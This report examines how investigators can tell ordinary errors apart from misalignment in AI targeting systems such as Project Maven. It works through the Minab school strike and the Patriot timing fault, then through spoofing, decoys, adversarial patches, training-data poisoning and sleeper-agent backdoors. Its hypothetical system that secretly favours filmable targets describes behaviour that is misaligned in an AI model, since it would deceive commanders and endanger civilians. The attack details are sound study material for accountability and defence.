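Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI targeting program, began with software that finds people and vehicles in drone video. It now includes the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, which combines data from many sensors to identify potential targets. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, and that the Pentagon made it a "program of record" in March 2026, which gives it long-term status.

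Few error rates for Maven are public. The earliest come from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites the book as saying that the first generation of models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%. In February 2024 Bloomberg published figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, whose soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow.

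An investigator could not use any of these figures as a baseline. They come without sample sizes, and it is unclear whether "accuracy" means the share of real objects that the software found or the share of its detections that were real. They also describe older versions of the software. But the drop in snow shows that a single average could badly mislead a commander.

Detection is also only one part of a targeting decision. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) describes an episode in the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review, and Maven's part in the episode became public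 only in 2026. If Barakat's account is right, the software's detection was correct and the error was treating the vehicle as hostile, so a measure of detection accuracy would count the episode as a success.

Laboratory tests provide more exact numbers, though for different systems. According to 24tv.ua's *Це доступно кожному*, a Ukrainian news report, the company Vals gave commercial AI models satellite images of an Iranian school that the United States had struck in February 2026. The school stood next to a military complex. Claude Opus 5.5 marked it as a target in 69% of ordinary trials and in 72% of trials that presented the scene as a game. With 100 trials of each kind, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Vals did not test the versions that companies supply to armed forces, so its results cannot be used as an error rate for systems in service.

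### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

The most detailed public attempt to compare outcomes with and without Maven concerns Somalia, where the software arrived at a US special forces base in December 2017. Shabibi's analysis, which Airwars published with The Intercept in November 2026, compares the strikes and casualties Airwars had documented in the two years before the software arrived with those in the two years after.

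| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came with the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The higher death rate per strike accounts for the other 19. More strikes would be expected if Maven worked as intended, because its purposes include finding more targets and speeding up attacks.

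The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). The difference is about 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5, so it could have arisen by chance even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

The rules for strikes also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Donald Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement for near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians. The Nation adds that the military could now attack anyone it deemed a member of the armed group al-Shabab, whether or not that person threatened the United States, and that fewer agencies had to vet an attack. Bot Mutiny lists two further changes that the 2026 analysis acknowledges: officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military used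 private contractors more.

The new, looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under the old and new rules. It would be better to compare those nine months with the period after December 2017, when the looser rules still applied and Maven was present. But nine months would include few strikes, and the other changes might still affect the results.

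The Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI is a larger problem. Shabibi concedes that it makes drawing significant conclusions about AI's role in civilian harm nearly impossible, and finds no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm. Even a list of those strikes would not identify a cause, because looser rules, an inaccurate detector, enemy deception and a system pursuing the wrong goal could all raise the death toll. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need to know what Maven recommended in each case, what it passed over and what the humans did with its advice.

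### US testing rules and the office that oversees them

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is meant to reduce the risk of failures that lead to unintended engagements. It requires realistic tests during development and under operational conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. If developers change the system, they must test it again to check that its critical safety features still work.

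The directive doesn't cover decision-support systems such as Maven, though other acquisition rules do. Even for the weapons it covers, a rule requiring new tests after a system changes is hard to apply when the change comes from accumulated memory and nobody has declared it.

Keeping records does not guarantee that anyone independent will examine them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues that no US rule requires an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm.

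The Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network, its new system of AI agents. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 94 staff to 46 at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently oversees operational testing. The armed services carry out most of the tests, so the cut mainly reduces the Pentagon's capacity to check their plans and results. If an agent's memory keeps changing, that checking has to continue after the system enters service.

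## Checking for stale data, software faults and human mistakes

Once an inquiry has its records and an error rate to compare them with, it can start ruling out ordinary combat error. It should check, in order, whether the information that went into the system was true, whether the software computed what it was written to compute, and whether people used the output as intended. Investigators who skip the first check may blame the software for repeating a false record, and skipping the second may lead them to blame an officer for relying on incorrect output.

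The most closely studied recent case is the US missile strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. US forces were using Maven to plan the campaign, and the public explanation for the strike changed several times over the following months.

### How the explanation for Minab changed

The school shared a walled compound with an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base and had been part of the base until it was converted about a decade earlier. Sources disagree on how many people died. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) cites Airwars, which has named 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites a Drop Site News count of at least 156. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives a figure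 of at least 175, and Egypt Independent cites an Iranian state media count of 168 children and 14 adults.

AI was initially suspected of causing the strike on the Iranian school, partly because of earlier reports that US forces had used Anthropic's model Claude in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Within two weeks, officials were calling human error a likely cause and new technology an unlikely one, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report published in the Oman Observer in March. Albergotti's sources blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and build target lists years before a war. He added that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have turned up the school. His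 argument concerns what an AI check could have caught and doesn't establish what Maven did.

In June the Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. In September Bloomberg described the findings of an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. According to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's report, the inquiry still listed outdated intelligence as a cause, and added heavy reliance on Maven, a compressed timetable and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

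The September account is broader than the March one, but it does not revive the original suspicion, because the reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school. No published account contains evidence of misalignment. However, most of the information about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials describing a report that the public cannot read.

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the strike, according to Hindustan Times, and by March 12 WYSU (2026) was reporting a preliminary assessment that put the US at fault. The available evidence included a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighboring base and years of satellite images. Iranian television also showed fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, though TIME (2026) could not verify where they were collected.

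The reason for the strike took longer to emerge. Evidence of outdated intelligence appeared within a week, and investigators sent their findings to US Central Command, which ran the campaign, in April. But the public did not hear about the reliance on Maven until September, more than six months after the strike. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. By early December, more than nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released the report.

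Technical difficulty probably explains only part of that delay. One official told Egypt Independent that the failures went back years and needed further study, but the plan to wait for the elections had nothing to do with evidence. After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month. However, the Minab investigators had a destroyed building to start from, which a headquarters would not have if it were investigating why its software ranked a command post too low.

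### Was the input true?

To check the input, investigators take each record that the recommendation relied on and compare it with independent evidence of the situation at the time. The input passes if every record was true when the system used it and no correction was waiting somewhere else. (Enemy deception can also make an input false, but finding it takes different checks.)

Minab fails this check because the US target record still listed the school as a military site. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area visible on Google Earth by 2017. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that satellite images showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch by 2018.

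"Stale data" is too simple a description of what went wrong. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the entrances, the play area and the pitch had appeared. A newer photograph might have helped, but the old one should already have raised doubts. In Albergotti's account, reviewers who didn't compare newer images with older ones had little reason to question the label.

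The US government also had the correction, but the analyst's 2019 note never reached the target database, a 1980s system called MIDB that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several more times without updating the entry. An investigator who asked only whether US intelligence had noticed the change would learn that it had, and might wrongly conclude that the input was correct. The investigator has to trace each piece of information to the system that used it.

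There may have been a second bad input. According to a September UN fact-finding report, described in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the US acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not adequately verify it. The mission called this reckless rather than merely negligent. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. An old label and a new, unverified tip are different faults with different remedies. Both could have contributed, and the target file would be needed to determine how much each did.

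Finding a false input also does not prove that it caused the error. To test this, investigators can replay the episode with only the false record corrected. Suppose Maven had listed or prioritized the site. If a copy of Maven given the label "school" left the site off its list, the old label would be enough to explain the recommendation. If the copy still listed the site, something else would have to be wrong as well. No public account mentions such a test. In the ranking example, staff would add the latest intelligence about the cellar and rerun the ranking. If the command post still ranked below trucks of less military value, stale data could not be the whole explanation.

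### Did the software compute what it was written to compute?

For the second check, investigators run the same version of the software on the same inputs, in the same state, and compare the result with the software's written specification. The software passes if it meets the specification under all the conditions it faced in service, including any its designers did not expect.

A failure in the Gulf War shows why the state of the system matters. On February 25, 1991, a Patriot air-defense battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US barracks and killed 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, reports that Army investigators blamed a timing error that grew during long, continuous operation. Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, published the details in 1992.

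The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second from when it was switched on. The software multiplied that count by one tenth to convert it to seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer cut the number off after 24 binary digits. Each tenth of a second therefore came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds.

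That was enough for the radar to lose a Scud, which travels more than a mile in a second. After the radar first detected an object, the software used the object's speed and the time to predict where it would appear next, and checked only that part of the sky. By then the predicted area was off by 687 meters. The radar found nothing there, and the battery never fired.

The Army already knew about the problem. On February 11 the Patriot project office received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours of running. Programmers had a corrected version ready on February 16. On February 21 the office warned users about "very long run times" without defining how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the strike. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists had given the update low priority because they doubted that anyone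 would run the computer that long without restarting it.

The Patriot's error was systematic, but the system had no unintended goal. The error always leaned the same way and grew by the same amount every hour until a restart reset it to zero. That dependence on running time points to a software fault. An error caused by a learned preference for filmable targets would depend on whether a target could be filmed, and a restart would not remove it.

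If investigators had replayed the recorded radar data on a freshly started copy of the software, its clock would have begun near zero and it would probably have tracked the Scud, so they would have missed the fault. To reproduce it, they would also have needed to restore the 100 hours of running time. Investigators replaying an AI agent's actions would likewise need to restore its retained memory and anything else that builds up between restarts.

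This check works less well for a system that learned its behavior. Investigators can compare the code that imports data, converts coordinates and attaches times with a specification, but nobody writes out the rule by which a trained model ranks one target above another. A misaligned system, such as the one in the ranking example, can therefore pass the second check with no errors in its code.

There is little public evidence about the software at Minab. Zee News reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned. Palantir, which built Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Palantir has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it may be right if nobody had asked for software that could detect outdated records. Investigators would need to see the contract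 or specification to confirm that, and Maven's logs to find out what the software did with the site. Maven's published accuracy figures would not help, because they measure how well it recognizes objects in images.

### Did people use the output as intended?

The third check compares people's actions with the procedure for using the system. Investigators look at what each reviewer saw, which underlying documents they opened, how long they took and what they rejected. People's use of the system passes if reviewers had time and independent information, carried out the required steps and could reject bad recommendations.

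According to published accounts, the Minab strike also fails this check. Central Command struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before the operation, which left only days to assess and approve the targets. A single panel working day and night for three days would have had a little over four minutes for each of 1,000 targets. The work was presumably divided among many teams, but nobody has published how long any of them spent on the school.

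Specialists including intelligence staff, imagery experts and lawyers reviewed it, and confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. Extra reviewers help only if they can notice different things. If five reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of catching a mistake, it gets past all of them about 3% of the time. But it may get past them almost every time if they all start from the same false record and have no reason to look further.

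Staff cuts had removed the people most likely to look further. Central Command had reduced its civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the school. The Pentagon had also cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered it to create. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that this cut stopped the center from updating the lists of sites that US forces must not strike. It is unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional procedure that checks the intelligence behind a target.

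Officials also told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. This sounds like automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output instead of checking it or acting on contrary evidence. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The accounts of Minab suggest the second error, with staff taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was sound.

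Automation bias is hard to classify because the person and the machine both contribute. An officer who skips a check has made a mistake, but the software's design can make that mistake more likely, for instance by displaying a 2015 record the same way as one from yesterday. Commanders also contribute when they set a pace that leaves no time for checking. After Minab, Palantir built tools to recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that humans may have missed. This suggests that better software might have prevented the staff's mistake, though it doesn't show that Maven was defective.

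Older systems had the same difficulty. *Machine Failing* quotes John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, who recalls an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because the money had already been spent. A setting changed this way would have looked like operator error in the log.

An experiment can separate some of these effects. Suppose two comparable groups of officers review the same 200 targets, 20 of which the testers know to be false. One group works without the system's recommendations and catches 14 of the 20. The other sees the recommendations and catches six. The difference of eight estimates how much the machine's advice weakened the officers' judgment, while the six false targets that the unaided group missed suggest poor information or training. The officers would have to work at wartime speed,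 because people with plenty of time may check things they would otherwise skip.

Automation bias is another reason to treat approvals as weak evidence about a system. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports testimony to Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

### Stopping at the first sufficient cause

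Investigators who find a real fault that could have produced the error are under pressure to close the case, especially during a war, but the fault may be only part of the explanation. When the destroyer USS John McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017 and ten sailors died, the US Navy at first blamed the crew. Later investigations also found problems with the ship's navigation software. An inquiry into Minab that blamed the outdated record and closed in March would have been right about the record but missed the reliance on Maven and the staff cuts.

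Finding an ordinary fault makes misalignment a less likely explanation for an error, but it doesn't make the system more trustworthy than it was before the error. Suppose that in the ranking example 20% of records on hidden targets are out of date, and that before the error there was a 5% chance that the system had learned to favor filmable targets. Assume that the two are independent, that either would push the command post down the list, and that nothing else could. The chance that at least one is present is 24%, so once the command post drops, the chance of misalignment rises from 5% to about 21% (5 divided by 24). If staff then find that the record was out of date, the chance falls back to 5%, because the stale record explains the error and the error no longer counts as evidence of misalignment.

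To learn more, the headquarters has to look at other errors. Suppose it finds 30 hidden targets that ranked too low over a month. If stale records were the only cause, all 30 targets should have one. If the system marks down hidden targets in general, only about six should have a stale record, in line with the ordinary rate. In that case, an inquiry that happened to pick one of those six could update its record, see the target rise on the list, and report a genuine fault and a successful repair, even though the other 24 targets still ranked too low.

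## Checking for spoofing, decoys and tampering by the enemy

If only six of the 30 hidden targets had stale records, the headquarters still has to explain why the other 24 ranked too low. It should check whether the enemy caused the errors before concluding that the system favors targets that can be filmed.

Rondeaux argues in *The Algorithmic Fog of War* that Ukrainian commanders cannot tell a malfunction from enemy action when their targeting software is disrupted. That may be true in the minutes they have to decide. An inquiry with good records and a few days can often do better, because most kinds of interference leave traces that a learned preference would not.

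### Jamming and false positions

Jamming drowns out satellite-navigation signals with radio noise, so a receiver can no longer determine its position. Spoofing is harder to notice because, as Kassas explains in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, a spoofed receiver seems to work normally while giving the wrong position. A targeting system that relies on that receiver could recognize a vehicle correctly but place it in the wrong village.

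Hunt (2026), in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, reports that interference disrupted navigation on more than 1,100 commercial ships in Gulf waters on February 28, the first day of the Iran war. Ships' instruments showed them at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. The shipping intelligence firm Windward found 21 new clusters of interference in the first 24 hours and 38 a day later. Another firm logged 1,735 incidents by March 3, typically lasting three to four hours.

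These errors occurred in a particular area, started and stopped at particular times, and affected ships with different owners and equipment. A preference that one targeting model learned in training could not cause that pattern. To apply the same test to the ranking example, staff would map known interference by hour and area and check whether the 24 targets fall inside it. They would then correct the false positions and rerun the ranking. If the command post ranks higher, the enemy's signals explain its low rank. A single episode may not provide enough evidence, because the system makes only about 33 recommendations in four hours and jamming also changes the error rate against which staff would judge them.

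Inspecting a GPS receiver may reveal little about spoofing because, as Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea* points out, a spoofed receiver has been tricked and is not malfunctioning. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after its displayed position jumped hundreds of miles south. Other receivers nearby, radio-monitoring logs and instruments that do not use satellites provide better evidence.

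False positions also spread through shared networks. Ships broadcast their satellite position to other vessels, shore authorities and tracking services, and Kassas describes how spoofing can fill these networks with "ghost ships". A headquarters that uses such a network may repeat the error far from any enemy transmitter, so mapping where its own systems went wrong might not reveal the link to spoofing. Investigators have to trace the position back to the receiver that first reported it.

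### Decoys

A decoy can fool a system without disturbing its software. The camera works and the classifier finds something shaped like a missile launcher, but the launcher is fake. Five weeks into the Iran war, the Israeli news site Ynet reported that Iran's many decoys had left US officials unsure what their strikes on launchers had destroyed.

Russia uses Chinese-made inflatable aircraft, tanks and air-defense systems, some of which cost only a few hundred dollars. According to TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*, manufacturers advertise models that also imitate heat and radar signatures, though advertisements are weak evidence of how well they work. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables* (2026) describes two aims: to make Ukraine use intelligence resources to verify every target, and to make it waste precision weapons. Nobody outside Russia seems to know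 how many decoys it has, because the customs category that covers them also includes camping and sports goods. An inquiry therefore has no reliable figure for how many to expect. Reports of decoys also need checking, since Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found that images said to show painted Iranian aircraft were AI-generated.

A good decoy should fool anyone with the same view, including human analysts and unrelated software. If analysts who have not seen the system's list choose the same fake trucks from the same images, the system probably has no fault of its own. A different sensor or a later photograph may confirm that a truck is a decoy by showing that it has never moved. Staff can then mark the decoys as fake and rerun the ranking. If real trucks of little value still rank above the command post, decoys are only part of the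 explanation.

Enemy deception and misalignment can reinforce each other. The enemy puts decoys in the open so that they will be noticed, which also makes them easy to film. A system biased toward filmable targets will therefore be more likely to target them than a sound one. If it mistakes many more decoys for real targets than analysts with the same images do, that difference is a reason to suspect the system. A strike on an inflatable truck may also produce excellent video, and if the developers later train the system on it as a success, the bias will grow.

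Rondeaux discusses Andrew Liptak's short story "Deficiency Agent", which combines enemy deception with misalignment. A child pulls a wagon full of old mobile phones, and a convoy's navigation AI mistakes their signals for a crowded street and redirects the convoy to a road where militants are waiting. Hours after the ambush, the soldiers learn that the AI had rerouted them to clean dust off a sensor tower's lens. An officer who found only the decoy or only the AI's odd priorities would have missed part of the explanation.

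### Inputs crafted to fool a classifier

An attacker who knows how a recognition model works can design a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, that means nothing to a person but lowers the model's confidence that a vehicle is there. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put poster-sized patches on car roofs and filmed the cars from about 40 meters above a side street and 60 meters above a car park. On the side street, the detector's confidence fell to between 20% and 34% of its usual level. Results varied more in the car park, including 21% in shade and 75% in sunlight. Woo and Lee knew everything about the detector, an older model, so an enemy who knew less would probably do worse.

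Errors caused by a patch stay with the patched object. A person viewing the same image sees a car with a strange poster on it, and a different model may still detect the car. Investigators can edit the patch out of the recorded image and run the image through the system again. They should also test a meaningless patch of the same size, because covering part of a vehicle has some effect regardless of the pattern. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut confidence by 29%, compared with 73% for a designed one. By contrast, a system that had learned to avoid hidden targets would keep ranking cellars too low whether or not anything was painted on them.

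Comparing sensors can quickly expose a visual patch meant to fool a camera's software. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested patches that might help an uncrewed attack boat get past a harbor's cameras. They hid the boat in up to 29% of attempts, and less often when the attacker knew less about the camera's AI model. No patch made the software relabel a hostile boat as harmless in any of the 420 configurations. Since a boat hidden from the camera still appears on radar, a radar track with no matching camera detection should raise an alarm.

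Physical disguise defeats that check. If an attacker makes the boat look like a fishing boat, the camera and the radar both report a boat, and neither raises an alarm. Reifschneider proposes checking whether it moves like the kind of boat it appears to be. The test combined recorded tracks of real traffic with simulated attacks. For boats labeled recreational that headed straight for the harbor at 15 to 20 knots from within four nautical miles, a check on how fast they were closing in caught 94–95%, while a check on speed alone caught 12%. Together, the two checks also raised false alarms on 12.3% of real recreational traffic. An attacker could evade both by approaching slowly, but this would give the defenders more time. The test was entirely digital and used ships' broadcast positions in place of radar.

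The same approach could help a headquarters that suspects deception. It should look for evidence that the enemy would find hard to fake, such as a supposed supply truck's movements over several days. This can show that the enemy has fooled a camera, but it is little help in judging how the system ranks targets it has identified correctly.

### Poisoned training data

An enemy can also interfere before a system enters service. Developers train language models on huge quantities of public text, some of which an attacker may be able to write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed share of the text, which would make large models hard to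 poison. The researchers on the 2025 paper came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the text, as in one earlier study, the attack would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length.

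The result shows that the number of poisoned documents needed does not grow in proportion to the amount of clean data, but it doesn't show that anyone could subvert a military system with 250 web pages. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior and easy to notice. More complicated behavior might take more documents, and some leading models are far larger than the ones in the study. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the poisoning would survive the later training that developers use to make models safe and helpful. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

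Target-recognition software may be harder to poison. In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues from the Dutch research organization TNO poisoned a detector of military vehicles so that a visible patch would trigger the attack. The attack worked only when they corrupted a substantial portion of the training images, which made them doubt its practicality, though they had only a small set of images. Existing methods for finding poisoned images performed poorly, so they built a better one, which learns to reconstruct normal images and flags those it reconstructs badly.

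An enemy could also try to poison a model without using a trigger, making it consistently worse at recognizing one type of vehicle. Liezenga and colleagues expect thorough testing to catch a complete failure of that kind, but a slight bias might escape. The bias would not vary with the enemy's position or radio emissions, and it would persist on clean inputs. From the outputs alone, it would look the same as a bias the model had picked up by accident.

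### Hidden triggers

CNAS describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models with hidden triggers, or backdoors. These "sleeper agents" passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behavior persisted through safety training, including training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behavior.

A narrow trigger should produce errors that switch on and off with one detail of the input. When Souly and colleagues trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger phrase, it usually still refused when they used a similar phrase. A preference for filmable targets would probably have a more gradual effect, ranking a half-covered truck between one in the open and one in a garage. Investigators can therefore change one feature of a recorded input at a time and see whether the ranking changes abruptly or gradually. An abrupt change suggests a trigger, though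 some ordinary software rules also have sharp cutoffs.

It is hard to know which feature to change. Suppose the trigger is a marking on a building. If staff correct false positions, remove the decoys and replay the day's inputs, the marking is still in the images and the system still errs. An investigator who assumed that interference always disappears on clean inputs would wrongly rule out the enemy. If staff instead replaced the images with a written description, the marking would be gone and the ranking would look right, but they might blame a poor photograph instead of the marking.

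An enemy might also choose a broad trigger, such as any underground entrance. The poisoned system would then rank cellars too low, much as a system that had learned to prefer filmable targets would, and it might be impossible to tell the two apart by testing their rankings. CNAS acknowledges that a compromised model may behave like a misaligned one, and that many of the same detection tools apply to both.

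To find where the fault came from, investigators have to look outside the model, at who supplied its training data and who could alter it. Finding planted documents that pair underground entrances with low value would be strong evidence of tampering. Not finding them would prove less. Souly and colleagues cite research in which a model learned a planted response that never appeared in its training data. CNAS recommends cryptographic methods that would let developers prove how they trained a model without revealing commercial secrets, but the training records needed for that proof have to exist before the inquiry starts.

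### Misalignment that enemy action brings out

Signs of interference are least reliable when the system was already misaligned. CNAS warns that an enemy's attempts to disrupt such a system may cause it to act on its unwanted aim. The errors would then follow the enemy's actions even though the enemy had not created that aim.

This could happen in the ranking example if the enemy jammed the video links from drones over one district. Targets there would become hard to film, and a system that prefers filmable targets would move them down the list. The errors would start with the jamming, stay within its range and end when it stopped. An investigator using the tests for jamming would blame the enemy. The commander might then order better radios, but the system would still rank cellars too low in other districts, because they are hard to film.

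Staff can replay a quiet day with no jamming to check whether the system already preferred targets whose strikes would be visible on video. They would tell the system that no video of the strikes would be available in one district, and leave all the intelligence about the targets unchanged. The targets' military value would be the same, so a sound system should rank them roughly as before. If the targets in that district fall in the ranking, the preference was there before the enemy acted. The test isn't perfect, because a system might reasonably take a lost video link as a sign that its information will soon be out of date.

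An enemy may also discover the preference and exploit it. If its command posts in cellars keep surviving, it will probably move more of them underground. Errors would then increase with enemy activity, even though the enemy had never tampered with the software or sent it a false signal. Moving headquarters underground is a normal precaution in war, so it would not look like an attack on an AI system.

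### An enemy that wants the system switched off

*The Future of Deception in War* (2025) defines deception as deliberately misleading a foe into actions that contribute to your goals. Switching off a useful targeting system could be one of those actions. If an enemy learns that three strange errors in a week will lead to a stand-down, it can force one by causing three such errors, possibly with only a few cheap decoys.

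There appears to be no public case of an enemy provoking a stand-down of an AI system in this way, but provoking a reaction is a familiar technique. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, published in War on the Rocks, describes a fake radio call that its author made near Pokrovsk, Ukraine, in January 2025, pretending to be in a trench and asking for help. Two minutes later, a drone spotted Russian soldiers coming out to check the trench, which showed that the Russians held it. An enemy could similarly stage a few errors and watch whether the pace of strikes changes. The author now runs a company that develops decoys, and he says their effect on automated classifiers is his proposal, not something he has observed.

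Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, warns that testing and training have not kept up with military AI, and that adversaries will exploit this gap. He wants troops to use AI with "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt". Commanders therefore have reason not to react to every anomaly, especially since a needless stand-down can also lead to deaths.

An anomaly is weaker evidence of misalignment if the enemy could have provoked it, even if the enemy did nothing on this occasion. Suppose again that there is a 5% chance that the system has learned to prefer filmable targets. If it has, the command post will certainly drop down the target list. If it hasn't, there is a 10% chance that some ordinary cause will have the same effect. Seeing the drop raises the chance of misalignment from 5% to about 34%. Now suppose the enemy could cause the same drop and would do so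 half the time, whether or not the system has learned that preference. Seeing the drop then raises the chance of misalignment only to about 9%.

A misaligned system benefits from that doubt as much as a sound one does. A commander who discounts every anomaly because the enemy might have staged it could leave a real fault in place for months. A commander would do better to discount only evidence that an enemy can stage. An enemy can park decoys on a road, but it cannot easily alter a closed test that uses inputs recorded before the enemy knew about the system. If the command post drops in that test, the 34% estimate still applies, unless the enemy has tampered with the model.

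There is also a case for restricting the system whatever the cause of its errors. If a few hundred dollars' worth of inflatable trucks can produce errors serious enough to suggest misalignment, they can also produce bad strikes. A commander could take the system off the tasks where it could be fooled without first knowing whether it had the wrong goal or was merely easy to fool.

This argument is strongest when the staged errors would have killed civilians or wasted scarce weapons. It is weaker when the errors are strange but harmless, such as a sudden change in a target's rank that any officer would notice, because an enemy could stage these only to reduce confidence in the system. Decoys also fool human analysts, and that is not treated as a reason to stop using them. Officers could instead limit the restriction to what the enemy has shown it can do. If decoy trucks misled the system, they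 could require a second sensor to confirm every truck while the system continued to rank other targets.

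## Testing whether the errors lean in one direction

Suppose the headquarters finds neither stale records nor enemy interference behind the 24 hidden targets that ranked too low. Staff were searching for errors of this kind, so all 24 would favor targets that can be filmed whether or not the system is misaligned. To learn whether the system's errors lean in one direction, staff have to collect errors of every kind, including trucks ranked too low and cellars ranked too high, and count how many favor targets that can be filmed and how many favor hidden ones.

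### Bias and variance

Statisticians split a system's error into two parts. Bias is the distance between its average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their own average. If staff square each error and average the results, the two parts add up exactly:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the command post should rank 10th, and staff run the same day's inputs many times. A system that ranks it 60th in every run has an average squared error of 50², or 2,500, all of it from bias. A system that ranks it 60th in half the runs and 10th in the other half has an average rank of 35th. Its bias is 25 places, so its squared bias is 625. Its variance is also 625, so its average squared error is 1,250.

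A system that consistently pursues the wrong aim should miss in the same direction each time, a pattern called bias. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic, used this idea to examine whether AI systems fail by pursuing a goal nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. Its measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error, which is 0 when a system's errors are perfectly consistent and 1 when they are pure scatter. The two systems above would score 0 and 0.5.

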